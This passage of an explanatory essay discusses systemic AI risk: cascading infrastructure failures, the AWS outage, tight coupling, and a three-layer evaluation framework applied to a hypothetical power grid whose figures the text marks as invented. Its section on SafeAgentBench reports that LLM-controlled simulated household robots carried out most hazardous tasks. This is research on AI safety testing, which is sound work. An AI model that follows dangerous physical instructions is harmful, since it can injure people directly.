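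One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread quickly than that societies can't recover, because most of what it disrupted recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts the complexity and calls for monitoring of warning signs and critical thresholds, but sets none and acknowledges that researchers still have to test models of these interactions against historical data. Until they do, the hypothesis could justify concern about almost any harm, so it does little to help someone choose what to work on.

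If the accumulative hypothesis is right, it is a mistake to separate severe risks from everyday ones, because unemployment and extreme inequality would be part of the path to catastrophe. This is the best argument about distribution for the distortion claim. The argument is weaker for environmental harm. Kasirzadeh lists energy use among AI's social risks but leaves it out of the five groups of problems that lead to catastrophe in the scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does include environmental risk among its six kinds of catastrophe, along with gradual loss of control, geopolitical conflict and the three that companies usually test for.

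### One fault, thousands of services

An outage at Amazon shows how quickly trouble can spread from shared infrastructure. On 20 October 2025, a fault disrupted a group of data centres in northern Virginia that Amazon rents to many other companies. In its published account, Amazon traced the problem to copies of a program that kept a database's network addresses up to date. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set during routine cleanup, which left the database with no address. Neither copy had broken down, but nobody had planned for that order of events. Banks, messaging apps and the AI search company Perplexity had problems, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

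Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe systems like this as tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part can rapidly affect many others. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are tightly coupled and very complex, because backups add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in a Michigan nuclear reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic, because designers can also reduce the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake.

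Because AI models are files, a company can restart a model in another data centre if one fails, so the disembodied view describes a real source of safety. But this works only if the company has spare chips elsewhere, which Anthropic might not have if Musk took back Colossus 1.

A 15-hour outage is a nuisance to someone writing an essay with a chatbot, but it could be far worse for a hospital that no longer employs enough people to work without AI. People who test a model's weights usually assume the power will stay on, and their tests can't show how dependent the hospital has become.

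### Robots that follow dangerous instructions

A chatbot usually needs a person to act on its words before anyone gets hurt, but a robot can cause harm directly. Whether an instruction is dangerous also depends on the robot's surroundings. For example, "Put the pan on the table" is harmless unless the pan is full of hot oil and a toddler is reaching for it.

In the 2025 version of *SafeAgentBench*, Yin and colleagues tested language models that controlled simulated household robots. They wrote 750 tasks, some safe and some hazardous, covering ten kinds of danger. The most cautious of the nine systems refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that were described in detail. Changing the language model behind a system made little difference. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-4, which refused many openly dangerous requests as a chatbot, so good behaviour in conversation did not carry over reliably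 to planning physical actions.

Nobody was in danger in these simulations, and more recent models may well do better. The poor results may have come from robot software that turned words into actions without checking for hazards, or from a weakness that all the models shared. Better training would help more with a shared weakness, while a speed limit or a sensor that detects people would help in either case.

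Most robot accidents would hurt one person at a time, which is far from a catastrophe, but the total harm could be much greater if many robots run the same model. If a million robots each took 1,000 actions a day and one action in 100,000 was a dangerous mistake, they would make 10,000 dangerous mistakes a day. Companies have begun working on common rules for such machines. In 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, starting with research laboratories and manufacturers.

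### Three layers of assessment for a power grid

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes assessing a system in three layers. Capability evaluation tests the technical parts by themselves. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens when people use the system. Systemic impact evaluation looks at effects on society, institutions, the economy and the environment, including those that appear only at large scale. For misinformation, evaluators would examine whether a model produces false statements, whether users believe them and whether public trust in the media declines. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises the proposal as holding that capability tests give early signs of possible harm but aren't sufficient evidence of real-world harm.

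A hypothetical electric utility supplies three million people and uses a model to advise its control room. The model forecasts demand and recommends which lines to switch on or off and, in an emergency, which districts should lose power. A human operator has to approve each recommendation. All the results and costs in the table are invented.

| Layer | What it finds | Cost | What remains hard to measure |
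|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model is wrong in 2% of simulated disturbances | $200,000 and one month | Disturbances that nobody thought to simulate |
| Human interaction | Operators catch 80% of the mistakes at first, but only 40% after a year, because they have come to trust the model | $2 million and one year | How operators behave in a real emergency, when they are tired and frightened |
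| Systemic impact | Neighbouring utilities use the same model, its data centre depends on the same grid, and emergency cuts fall mostly on poorer districts | $5 million a year for as long as the model is in use | The chance of a chain of failures that has never happened before |

Suppose the model makes 500 recommendations a week, of which ten are wrong. In the first month, operators approve two of the ten, and after a year they approve six. The model's weights and capability score haven't changed, but three times as many mistakes reach the grid.

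The systemic layer can change the estimate much more. Suppose three neighbouring utilities each face a 1% chance that their model will give disastrous advice in a severe storm. If they use different models whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three models fail is one in a million. If they use the same model and the storm triggers the same flaw in each control room, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred. Testing the model more carefully would help lower the 1%, but it wouldn't reveal that the utilities all use it.

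A blackout could shut the model down just when grid operators need its advice to restore power, because its data centre runs on the same grid. Backup generators would keep it running until they ran out of fuel.

The harm from a power cut also depends on who loses power. In a heatwave, a utility may have to cut 100 megawatts. Its contracts might protect data centres and large factories, so the model, as instructed, recommends cutting power to the same poor districts each time. The grid stays stable and the model passes its test. But more people may die than if the utility had cut the same amount of power to factories or offices, because many residents of those districts are old and have no other way to stay cool. An assessor who considers only the number of megawatts cut will get the number of deaths wrong. Those deaths would be a severe harm, though far short of human extinction.

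Cost and access are both good reasons to begin with capability. If the model fails a one-month test, the utility need not spend millions assessing the other layers, and a recipe app doesn't need as thorough an assessment as a power grid. A developer can test its own model at any time, but only the utility can let researchers into the control room, and only the neighbouring utilities know what they have bought. To assess all three layers, an AI company would need the utilities' cooperation, which a regulator may have to require.

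Some of the systemic effects will appear only after the utility starts using the model. The utility could begin with one district, wait to expand until it knows the operators' error rates, and hold regular drills with the model switched off. The drills would cost little compared with a blackout, but they would protect people only if the utility kept enough staff who can run the grid by hand.
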